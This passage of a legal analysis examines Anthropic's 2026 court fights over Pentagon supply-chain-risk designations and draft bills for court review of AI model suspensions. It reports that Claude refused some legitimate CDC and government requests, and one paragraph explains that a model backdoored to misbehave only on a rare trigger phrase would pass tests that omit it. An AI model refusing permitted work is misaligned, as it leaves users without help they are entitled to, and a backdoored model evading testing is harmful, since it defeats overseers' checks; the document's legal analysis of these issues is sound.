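| Remote shut-off: Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation | Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon has deployed | It no longer made the claim |
| Backdoors: the Pentagon would be running a "black box" that might hide biases or backdoors | Anthropic has no access to deployed models and cannot see the Pentagon's prompts | It identified no backdoor and reported no tampering from its own audit |
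| Drift: Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data | A deployed model is static and does not change by itself | It offered no evidence of drift |
| Poisoned updates: Anthropic could corrupt a later version before delivery | Each version is a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before use | This became its main argument |

Only Anthropic had supplied engineering evidence, so Lin did not have to choose between rival engineers. Michael had not described, even in outline, how the company could access a model running on the Pentagon's systems, and he did not dispute Anthropic's sworn statement that it could not. The government's lawyer told Lin in March that he knew of no evidence that Anthropic could change a model without the Pentagon's consent. He added that an audit was under way.

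The first three claims were basic factual mistakes about how Anthropic delivers its product, and the company could easily have corrected them if officials had shown it the memorandum before acting on it. Anthropic first saw the memorandum on March 17, in the government's reply to its lawsuit. Lin relied on this when she held that the company should have had a chance to respond before the designation.

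The claim about updates is harder to dismiss. The Pentagon's testers gave each new Claude model prompts that resembled real military tasks and compared its behavior with that of earlier models and with human responses. But testers can find only the faults that their prompts bring out. A model trained to misbehave only when a prompt contains a rare phrase would pass any test that left the phrase out. The government could have asked an expert to explain this to Lin, but it offered no evidence that its testing would miss sabotage, so she accepted Anthropic's account. Her ruling is good authority for requiring officials to support such a claim with evidence, but it does not establish that testing reliably catches a sabotaged model.

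Michael had also written that Anthropic demanded an "approval role" in military operations. He later explained that he meant a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders had discussed exceptions to their two restrictions and said the Pentagon would have to call for permission. The company was offering flexibility, though a commander might reasonably dislike having to call a supplier during a crisis.

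### From shut-off to updates

The government's main theory changed within a week. On March 17, Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic filed its technical evidence three days later. In his next declaration, on March 24, Michael dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and discussed only the danger of updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern."

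James Harlow, for the Justice Department, made the best case for the new theory at a July 30 hearing, which Parloff (2026) covered live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Harlow argued that soldiers can take a rifle apart to check it, but nobody can inspect a frontier AI model that way. He said the Pentagon needs the newest models, and that each one gives the developer another chance to build in a hidden restriction reflecting its own moral views. He pointed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some legitimate requests in 2025, and argued that such a refusal during combat could cost lives.

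Lin answered that the health agency in the example had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. She said the wider argument applied to every AI developer. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the opacity of AI could not explain why the Pentagon had singled out Anthropic.

The remaining issue was whether Anthropic could be trusted. Harlow cited the company's refusal of the contract terms, its statements to the press, and a question one of its executives had asked another contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. The record did not show what the executive had asked, and Harlow said the question was unsuitable for a public filing. Before the designation, Amodei had assured officials that the company did not object to the operation. Michael Mongan, Anthropic's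 lawyer, argued that a real saboteur would have accepted any terms and kept quiet.

By this stage the technical finding had become a prediction about character, like the one the Navy had made about Thomas Egan. But section 3252 gives the Pentagon less discretion than it has over security clearances, and Lin decided for herself what the law meant by an "adversary." She read the law as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. She called it "deeply troubling" to treat any vendor who questions the Pentagon as its adversary, in a passage of her March opinion quoted in Mondaq's *The Orwell Card*.

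The government asked for the deference that courts give, under *Baltimore Gas*, to predictions within an agency's special expertise. Lin replied that the designation failed even under the greatest deference, because officials had given no specific reason to expect sabotage.

Mongan called the change of theory powerful evidence of pretext, and Lin counted it against the government. It is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Michael had mentioned poisoned training data in his original memorandum and the government's lawyers were falling back on one of his lesser arguments. A switch to a reason Michael had never given would have been more suspicious, and the *Chenery* principle would probably have barred it.

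### How the judge managed without technical expertise

Most of Lin's reasoning would apply to any product. She looked first at the dates of the documents that officials cited to support the designation. Nearly all were from March 2 or later, after Hegseth had announced the result. The exception was an outside firm's preliminary report from February 26, which contained no evidence of the risks Michael described. The government answered that an official may begin with a preferred outcome, as the Supreme Court accepted in *Biden v. Texas* (2022). But the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering its decision, while Michael produced his memorandum one business day after Hegseth's post.

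Lin then looked for Hegseth's analysis of milder measures. Hegseth had written that none was reasonably available, and he sent six identical letters to congressional committees, but he never named a measure he had considered. The obvious one was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Government lawyers argued in court that Anthropic could still be a subcontractor if the Pentagon did this. Michael had not raised that problem in his memorandum, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules seem to have ways to address it.

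The risk assessment also came from the wrong official. The regulations required one from the under secretary for intelligence, and Michael held a different post. He said that reorganizations in 2025 had made his office responsible for AI supply chain risks, but nobody had amended the regulations. The government conceded procedural errors but called them harmless. Lin disagreed, because a court can excuse such an error only if it clearly made no difference. An intelligence official who took no part in the negotiations might have reached another conclusion. If a seizure law required a named testing agency to evaluate the model, a judge could likewise check who had done the evaluation without understanding its technical content.

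The government's conduct did not fit its stated fear either. Days before the designation, Hegseth had treated Anthropic as essential to national security by threatening to use the Defense Production Act. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here." In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

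A television interviewer had asked Michael why the military was still using Claude in Iran if the company was a genuine risk, and he had replied that removing it would take time, according to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's Soul Creates a Supply Chain Risk*. That is a fair explanation for a gradual phase-out, but not for seeking a new contract. The Defense Production Act threat is more ambiguous, since a government can badly need a product and still distrust the company that makes it.

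Evidence of this kind would often be weaker in a seizure case. Officials who took over a model because amateurs could misuse it could keep using it without contradicting themselves. A judge would learn more from what the officials had done before the seizure. If they had known about the danger for months and let the company keep selling the model, they would have trouble explaining why it had suddenly become an emergency.

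Lin's checks are good at catching officials who have not done the work, but much less useful when officials have done it. A government that took six weeks, assigned the right official, wrote a page on alternatives and stayed off social media would have passed every check, even if its technical claims were wrong.

### An outside declaration about how Claude works

Lin normally had to rely on the administrative record, but it contained nothing about how the Pentagon deploys or tests Claude. Most of the evidence on those points came from a sworn declaration written for the lawsuit by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had worked with the Pentagon on integrating the model.

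Lin admitted the declaration as background for the APA claim. Ninth Circuit precedent lets a judge use outside evidence to understand a technical subject well enough to assess the agency's reasoning, but not to decide whether the agency made the right choice. The government had weakened its objection by citing Ramasamy's account of the testing. It had also added to the record two declarations that Michael wrote after the designation.

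Government lawyers argued that Anthropic should have sent its evidence to the Pentagon instead. Lin found that this made little sense, because the company learned the basis for the designation only after it sued.

She also found enough evidence of bad faith to consider documents outside the record, so she admitted Michael's "very close" email too. She said her conclusion did not depend on either document.

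That precaution was sensible because background and argument are hard to separate here. In stating that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model, Ramasamy both explained the technology and refuted Michael's central claim. An appeals court could decide that Lin had used the statement for the forbidden purpose. The risk would be greater if a seized lab's engineers told the judge that the government's test was badly designed, because that bears directly on whether the decision was right. They would do better to explain how such tests work and what a competent report would normally include.

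Anthropic's constitutional claims gave it another way to get evidence before the court. Lin noted that judges reviewing such claims are not limited to the administrative record, so she could freely use Ramasamy's declaration when deciding whether the government had denied the company due process or punished it for its speech. A lab challenging a seizure would have a strong practical reason to include a due process claim, even if its main complaint was that the finding was false.

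### Deciding whether the stated reason was the real one

Lin's broadest ground was the First Amendment. A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms would have led to the designation even if Amodei had never spoken publicly.

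Lin did not believe this because the two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and Hegseth first raised the idea of a designation after the dispute had reached the newspapers. Michael had also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. A lab facing seizure could use this argument only if it had criticized the government and officials had made the mistake of mentioning that criticism.

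Pretext also matters under the APA, and the leading case is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the census to ask people whether they were citizens, and he said the answers would help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court found a "significant mismatch" between his decision and his explanation, which it considered contrived. It added that judges need not be more naive than ordinary citizens.

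A year earlier, in the travel ban case, *Trump v. Hawaii*, the Court had examined motive much less closely. It assumed that it could look behind the President's proclamation, but asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to its stated security purpose, a test that a government can nearly always meet. Lin followed the census case instead. Under the *Hawaii* approach, the Pentagon might have won just by pointing out that sabotage of military software is a real danger.

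The two decisions did not collide at the time, because one was about foreigners entering the country and the other was about a domestic agency with no security rationale. Anthropic's case had elements of both. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, an analysis that appeared before the August judgment, proposes three questions for such cases:

1. Is the action an operational judgment or a legal sanction? Deciding which software to use in a weapons system is operational. Pressing other companies to shun a supplier is a sanction.
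2. Do the consequences fit the risk that the law addresses? A ban on Claude at agencies with no military role does little to prevent sabotage of military systems.
3. Does the record support the stated reason or contradict it?

Under this proposal, courts would defer heavily to operational judgments but apply the census case to sanctions whose stated reason does not match the record. The proposal fits several other recent rulings. Judges have blocked executive orders that used clearances and contracts to punish law firms for representing the President's opponents, and one judge ordered the government to restore the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers.

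Critics of pretext review worry that it would draw judges into security matters they do not understand, which was Justice Blackmun's concern in *Egan*. Justice Clarence Thomas also objected, in his dissent in the census case, that political opponents can always accuse the executive of bad faith. The reply in Just Security is that a judge would only compare a stated reason with the documents, which is ordinary judicial work. This reply is persuasive for the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, where the documents were few and the contradictions were plain. It would be less persuasive if the documents were classified evaluations that the judge could not interpret.

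The first question would cause the most trouble in a seizure case. The company's lawyers would call the seizure of its weights a sanction because the legal consequences for the company are severe. The government would reply that it was containing a dangerous object, as it might quarantine a laboratory, not punishing the company. Both descriptions are reasonable, and the level of review would depend on which one the judge accepted.

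Officials can also protect themselves by keeping hostile language out of their orders. Lin distinguished a 2026 Ninth Circuit decision about an executive order that affected federal employees' unions. That order contained no retaliatory language and had a legitimate basis in national security, so hostile remarks in an accompanying sheet of talking points did not invalidate it. Trump and Hegseth, however, put hostile language in the directives themselves.

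### The limits of Anthropic's victory

Anthropic lost the claim that most resembled the steel companies' case. It cited *Youngstown* to argue that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin answered that under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a claim that a president has exceeded his statutory powers is not automatically a constitutional claim, and that Anthropic had not shown that Trump lacked constitutional authority of his own. If the President directly ordered the seizure of a lab, the lab could face the same difficulty, though taking private property is a much clearer intrusion than declining to buy software.

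Anthropic won a stronger remedy than the one Hesai had won a few days earlier, which left that company on the Pentagon's list. Lin canceled Anthropic's designation outright because she found it violated the substance of section 3252 as well as its procedures. She also barred agencies from carrying out Trump's directive and refused the government even a seven-day pause. Officials had complied with her March injunction for more than five months and could not name any harm it had caused.

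But she did not require anyone to use Claude. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, note that the Pentagon may still turn down Anthropic's products contract by contract. Harlow had said at the July hearing that the department expected to finish removing them by September 30. A company that wins a procurement case may therefore clear its name but still lose the government's business. A lab that won a seizure case would want its property back, and a judge who ordered the weights returned would bear much more responsibility than one ruling on procurement if the government's warning proved right.

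The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank that had backed the government in the D.C. Circuit, criticized the ruling the next day. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with Lin that invoking national security cannot end judicial review, but objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer argued that a company that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

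Thayer's argument is a convincing reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Lin's order allows, but it is a less convincing defense of the designation. Section 3252 is about sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and a supplier that openly refuses certain work is a different problem. The argument also assumes that Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivery or would secretly alter the next one. The government abandoned the first claim and offered no evidence for the second. Congress could write a broader law that covered unreliable suppliers as well as hostile ones, and a court would then have less reason to look for malice.

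The government had appealed the March injunction on April 2, as Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reported, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Later that month, the Ninth Circuit paused the appeal until the D.C. Circuit decided the parallel case. Lee and colleagues expected the August judgment to supersede that appeal and give the government 60 days to file a new one. On September 25, about halfway through that period, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the other statute.

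## Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit: a second court upholds the exclusion

Twenty-nine days after Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, the D.C. Circuit ruled against it. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges held that the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The dispute and the Michael memorandum were the same as in California, but the 2018 law defines a supply chain risk more broadly. On the majority's reading of that law, Anthropic had already admitted much of what the government needed to show.

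### A law with its own court

The Act's main power, in 41 U.S.C. § 4713, lets an agency head refuse contracts with a technology supplier and stop other contractors from using that supplier on the agency's work. As under section 3252, the agency head must first find in writing that national security requires the exclusion and that no milder measure is reasonably available. The finding must also state which kinds of action the agency may take.

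A supply chain risk is the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The person must act "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works or the information on it. Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate."

A supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before the agency head decides. If the agency head determines that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, he may "temporarily delay" the notice, but he must hear the supplier as soon as practicable after dealing with the urgent problem. Hegseth used this exception.

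Under a companion provision, 41 U.S.C. § 1327, a supplier has 60 days from notification to petition the D.C. Circuit, and no other court may review action taken under section 4713. Anthropic therefore had to sue twice, and Lin could not cancel this exclusion when she canceled the other one. A seizure law might copy this arrangement, since it gets a case to an appeals court in one step. But the lab would lose the chance for a trial like the one Judge Immergut held over the Portland troops, because appeals judges work from documents.

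Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic filed its petition on March 9. On April 8, the judges refused to suspend the exclusion. They heard argument on May 19 and ruled on September 25, 200 days after the petition, although they had agreed to expedite the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products on March 6 and allowed 180 days for it. That period ended about three weeks before the ruling.

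### The stay

Because a case can take longer than the action it challenges, a company's first request is usually for a stay pending review. A court considering one asks four questions:

1. Has the company made a "strong showing" that it is likely to win?
2. Will it suffer irreparable harm without a stay, meaning harm that a later victory could not undo?
3. Would a stay injure the other side?
4. Where does the public interest lie?

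When the other side is the government, judges treat the injury to it and the public interest as a single question.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* reproduces most of the panel's order. The judges decided the stay request by comparing harms and did not address who was likely to win. They called the legal issues "novel and difficult" and found little precedent on them.

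Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges accepted that it would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they thought the harm was mainly financial, even where the company described it in constitutional terms. They reasoned that a hearing before the exclusion would have been valuable only as a way to keep its contracts, and that Anthropic had not shown that the exclusion had discouraged it from speaking. Amodei's own statements hurt the company's case, because he had told the public that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and told employees that people saw them as heroes and that they were second in the App Store.

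The judges refused the stay. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court management of how the military obtains AI during an active military conflict. A stay would have made the armed forces keep dealing with a supplier they no longer wanted, one that regularly updated its product and whose chief executive was publicly accusing the Pentagon of lying. Judge Henderson, who later dissented, joined the other two judges in this order.

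Lin had reached the opposite result on the other designation two weeks earlier, and by August officials could not name any harm that her injunction had caused. That is weak evidence about the harm a stay in Washington would have done, because the Pentagon could keep removing Claude under section 4713 the whole time.

A lab whose weights the government had taken would have a better case on some of these points. Its loss would not be "contained," and a stay would not force the military to buy anything. But the panel counted Anthropic's losses as irreparable because the company could not recover them if it won. The government might owe a seized lab just compensation, and its lawyers would argue that this made the lab's losses recoverable. The lab should answer that money cannot make weights secret again once officials have copied them. Officials would also be predicting deaths, a graver harm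 than the unreliable software the Pentagon predicted, and judges who would not override the Pentagon about a supplier are likely to take that prediction seriously.

The judges ended their April order with questions for the lawyers. The one technical question was whether and how Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" the Pentagon received them or their updates. The government won in Washington on Anthropic's ability to affect the models before delivery, having struggled in California over its ability to do so afterward.

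### What Anthropic had already admitted

At the May argument, two of the judges voiced concern about relying on a product nobody fully understands. Judge Gregory Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

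Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that he read "manipulate" in the law to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow." Neither definition requires a bad motive. Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions," but he held that the definition of a risk depends on what the company does, not why.

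The rest followed largely from facts that Anthropic did not dispute. The company trains restrictions into Claude and has blocked it from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a written constitution of broad principles. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said these include balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm, and respecting privacy and political freedom. Amodei had explained that the training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality." Under Katsas's definitions, a company that does this controls its product's design in a way that can deny the user a function.

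The majority also had evidence that the problem was more than theoretical. Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor a question about a military operation. The California record did not show what the executive had asked, but in Washington, Anthropic itself put news reports into the record. According to Bot Mutiny, those reports described the company raising concerns with the contractor, Palantir, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding, but even a misunderstanding during an operation would leave commanders unsure whether Claude would do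 what they needed.

This argument is much stronger than the one Michael began with, and it doesn't depend on anyone at Anthropic being dishonest. A commander using a model trained on broad principles has to guess how it will respond to an order nobody has tried before. Testing helps but can't cover every order. Anthropic writes the principles, trains each new version, and had just told the Pentagon that it would not allow two military uses.

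Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote kill switch, but Katsas found sufficient risk in its updates to Claude, even if they worked exactly as Anthropic intended. He wrote that the company shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Lin had rejected a similar argument about updates because officials had no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage one.

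Katsas dealt only briefly with milder measures. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) stressed that the company was not trying to force the Pentagon to do business with it. The brief said the Pentagon could choose other suppliers through ordinary procurement rules, and argued that Hegseth should also have considered narrower exclusions and operational controls. Katsas replied that once Hegseth had identified the risk, he could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every contractor's every use of Claude. That is a sensible way to run a department in wartime, but it is less convincing as a reading of a law that allows exclusion only when nothing milder is reasonably available, since nearly every milder measure involves some delay, expense and uncertainty.

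The majority held that it owed the Pentagon "more deference" on questions involving "assessments of national security." It does not seem to have deferred on the meaning of the law. Judging by CCIA's page references, Katsas spent about ten pages working out the definition himself, as one would expect after *Loper Bright*. But his definition left the government very little to prove. Once "manipulate" covered openly training a model to refuse some tasks, the case no longer depended on whether Anthropic could reach a deployed model or whether the Pentagon's testers would catch a sabotaged one.

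A lab could lose a seizure case in the same way. Suppose the law allowed the government to seize any model that "could assist" in making a biological weapon. Developers test for this themselves, and a lab might well report that its model gives experts some help with some steps. If a court read "assist" to mean any help at all, the government would hardly need its classified evaluation, because the lab's own safety report would show that the model met the standard.

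### A hearing after the decision

Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had no good reason to use the urgent route, since he had invoked an urgent national security interest in a single sentence without explaining the urgency. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse notes that the Pentagon was meanwhile requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. With that much time, Hegseth could perhaps have spent a few weeks hearing from Anthropic before acting. The six-month period does not prove the urgency was false, however, because an army may need time to replace a tool it distrusts.

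The majority did not decide whether the matter was urgent under the statute. On March 19, the Pentagon had sent Anthropic a further notice with its supporting papers. The company responded, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to change his decision. Katsas held that any mistake about the urgent route was therefore harmless, because the company had "already mounted a failed challenge" and could no longer show that missing an earlier hearing had hurt it. On the constitutional claim, however, he accepted that the matter was urgent and held that the Pentagon could therefore act first and hear from the company afterwards.

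The government told the court about the June decision the week it was made and asked for the case to continue, and Anthropic agreed but complained that it should have been told sooner (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). The company then challenged the new decision in a second, protective petition (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The court combined the two petitions on June 24 and later denied both.

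This is hard to reconcile with the Hesai ruling, which Judge Garcia had written for the same court five weeks earlier. Garcia had required a specific reason for postponing a company's reply, and had refused to assume that a proper reply would have changed nothing. The cases do differ, because the Pentagon considered Anthropic's answer and decided on it, whereas Hesai saw the record only after its second listing was final. But that difference perhaps should not count for much, since Hegseth was reconsidering a result he had announced publicly in February.

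This part of the ruling would greatly help the government defend a seizure. Officials could take the weights on a claim of urgency, send the lab their unclassified evidence two weeks later, read its reply, and confirm the seizure while the lawsuit was still pending. They would then argue that the later hearing had cured any defects in the original decision. The lab's best answer is that reconsideration can restore a lost contract but cannot erase what officials have learned from its model in the meantime.

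### Contract or speech

Katsas agreed with Lin that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the government had taken serious action against the company, but he disagreed about the reason for that action. In the passage that Reason reprinted, he pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and that the Pentagon had nevertheless included it in a $200 million contract and tried to expand the relationship. In January 2026 Amodei published a long article calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon went on negotiating. Hegseth acted only after the company refused his contract term.

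In the post announcing the exclusion, Hegseth had also denounced Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology." Katsas thought such language "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official act is lawful. In any case, he wrote, the post directly addressed the refused contract term, so the dispute was fundamentally contractual.

Lin had found retaliation in much the same sequence of events, partly because talk of a designation began only after newspapers reported the dispute. Katsas's account explains the earlier years without conflict well, since advocacy alone had not provoked the Pentagon. But Amodei's refusal on February 26 both rejected the contract term and was a public statement, so the dates cannot show which one Hegseth was punishing. Michael's complaint about the company's hostile manner in the press is better evidence, and it supports Lin's reading.

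The majority's conclusion also depends partly on the Pentagon having been a customer. Katsas wrote that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to continue a contractual relationship it considered a security risk. A lab facing seizure would not be asking the government to continue such a relationship.

### Henderson's dissent

Judge Henderson had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the argument, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*. Her dissent addressed only the meaning of the statute and not due process, even though she had written *Ralls*, which discusses a company's right to reply at length. If the statute did not cover Anthropic's conduct, the exclusion was unlawful and she did not need to reach the constitutional claims.

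She read "manipulate" in light of the words before it. It ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," and lawyers usually read a general phrase after such a list as covering more things of the same sort. She also concluded from the law's history that Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors" who work by deception. Anthropic had written its restrictions into a contract and argued about them openly. In her view, the law did not apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked.

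A fair reply is that "maliciously" modifies only one item on the list, and Congress would hardly have needed the word there if every item already required a bad motive. Congress also wrote "adversary" into section 3252 but "any person" into this law, which suggests that it wanted this law to reach further. But "any person" settles only who can create the risk, and Henderson was writing about what that person has to do to create it.

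Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's statements described a different kind of threat. Judges differ on how much such statements should count, and others share Katsas's preference for the enacted words. But "manipulate" has both a neutral and a sinister sense, and a dictionary cannot show which one Congress meant.

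Henderson's most persuasive argument was that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat too. The problem extends beyond contract terms, because a developer that trains its model to refuse help with nerve gas is also controlling the design to deny a function. Katsas could answer that the Secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are unavailable, which should protect a company whose restrictions nobody objects to. But the majority gave those findings little scrutiny, so this protection would depend mostly on the Secretary's good judgment.

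### Where the two courts disagree

| Issue | Judge Lin, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary," in a law she read as aimed at covert acts | "Any person," whatever the motive |
| The decisive risk | Sabotage, for which officials had no evidence | Restrictions trained openly into each version, which could stop Claude from doing what commanders need |
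| The evidence | A thin administrative record, with outside declarations as background | The Michael memorandum, Anthropic's account of its training, news reports, and the later exchange between the two sides |
| Milder measures | Hegseth never named one he had considered | Hegseth could choose a clean break |
| Late notice | Violated due process | Constitutional because of the need for speed, with any breach of the statute harmless |
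| Motive | Retaliation for speech | Refusal of a contract term |
| Deference | The designation failed even under the greatest deference | "More deference" on assessments of national security |

The courts disagreed about what counts as a risk mostly because the statutes differ. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, and a judge could consistently hold that Anthropic is not a saboteur but that its product is a risk under the 2018 law. The courts also differed little on the engineering. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could reach a deployed model or would corrupt an update, and Katsas's reasoning did not require such evidence.

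The evidence differed partly because of timing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the administrative record "slim," and most of what Lin learned about how the Pentagon uses Claude came from a declaration written for the lawsuit. The 2018 law required the Pentagon to hear Anthropic after an urgent exclusion, so by September the D.C. Circuit also had the company's reply and a second decision. Anthropic's explanations of how carefully it trains Claude supported the case against it.

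The courts' disagreement over milder measures is harder to attribute to differences between the statutes, since both require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin looked for evidence that Hegseth had considered any and found six identical letters. Katsas asked whether it was reasonable to want a clean break. A government with a weak record would much prefer Katsas's approach, including in a seizure case, where milder measures might include guarding the model weights or delaying release.

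The two courts also disagree about the Constitution. Lin's case covered more, including Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's attempted ban on all business with Anthropic. That explains some of the disagreement but not all of it, because both courts were judging the motives of the same officials over the same few days.

Anthropic's victory in California did not get Claude back into the Pentagon, because the exclusion under section 4713 is enough to keep it out. Officials planning a seizure would therefore have good reason to cite every statute that might fit, and the lab would then have to successfully challenge the use of each one.

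### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider or, failing that, the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility, and that the majority was wrong to call the missing notice harmless. It also argues that an American company now gets less protection than alleged foreign terrorist groups, and that Hegseth's words are evidence of retaliation.

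The comparison with terrorist groups may be the company's best point. The D.C. Circuit developed its rules on notice in the terrorism cases, and both *Ralls* and *Hesai* drew on them. Full courts exist partly to keep panels consistent with one another, and this court demanded a specific reason for haste in August but accepted a more general one in September, which leaves an apparent inconsistency to resolve. The speech argument looks harder because the full court would have to read the events of February differently from the panel, and judges seldom rehear a case just for that.

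The court had not ruled on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive. These cases show that the full court is willing to reverse such rulings, but not how often it has left them alone. If the court agrees to rehear the case, it will ordinarily throw out the panel's judgment first, and government lawyers would lose a precedent they could cite in the next dispute over an AI model. If it refuses, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

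## Bills that would write court review into AI law

Congress wrote both statutes in the Anthropic cases to protect government systems from untrustworthy suppliers, and neither makes a model's dangerous abilities a condition for using the power it grants. Four proposals that circulated in Washington in the second half of 2026 would add that condition. All four would put the Commerce Department in charge, but they differ in what a judge would do and when. None had become law by December 4.

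### A court order before officials can block a model

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its case there, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

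Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators who check the labs' models. That standard would displace much of the case law on technical findings, including the deference to scientific predictions under *Baltimore Gas*. The judge would make the prediction using evidence supplied by officials.

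The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model in use. A sensible judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since the petition would be almost entirely about it, but the developer's lawyers could argue that Congress had left it out on purpose.

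Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, adds that a single court in Washington would hear these cases and could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The model would stay in use until the court acted. The draft was unfinished, with some time limits still blank or in brackets.

Anthropic had reasons to want a judge involved. In a June essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported letting the government block dangerous models but asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." Days later, officials sent what Lawfare called a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts." The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying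 that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted. Cimino promised to rewrite the wording on overriding state laws, but that change would not affect the court's role.

### An order first and a court later

The FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on July 23 with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." Its harm thresholds match those in Anthropic's draft, and it defines "imminent" as "present or impending."

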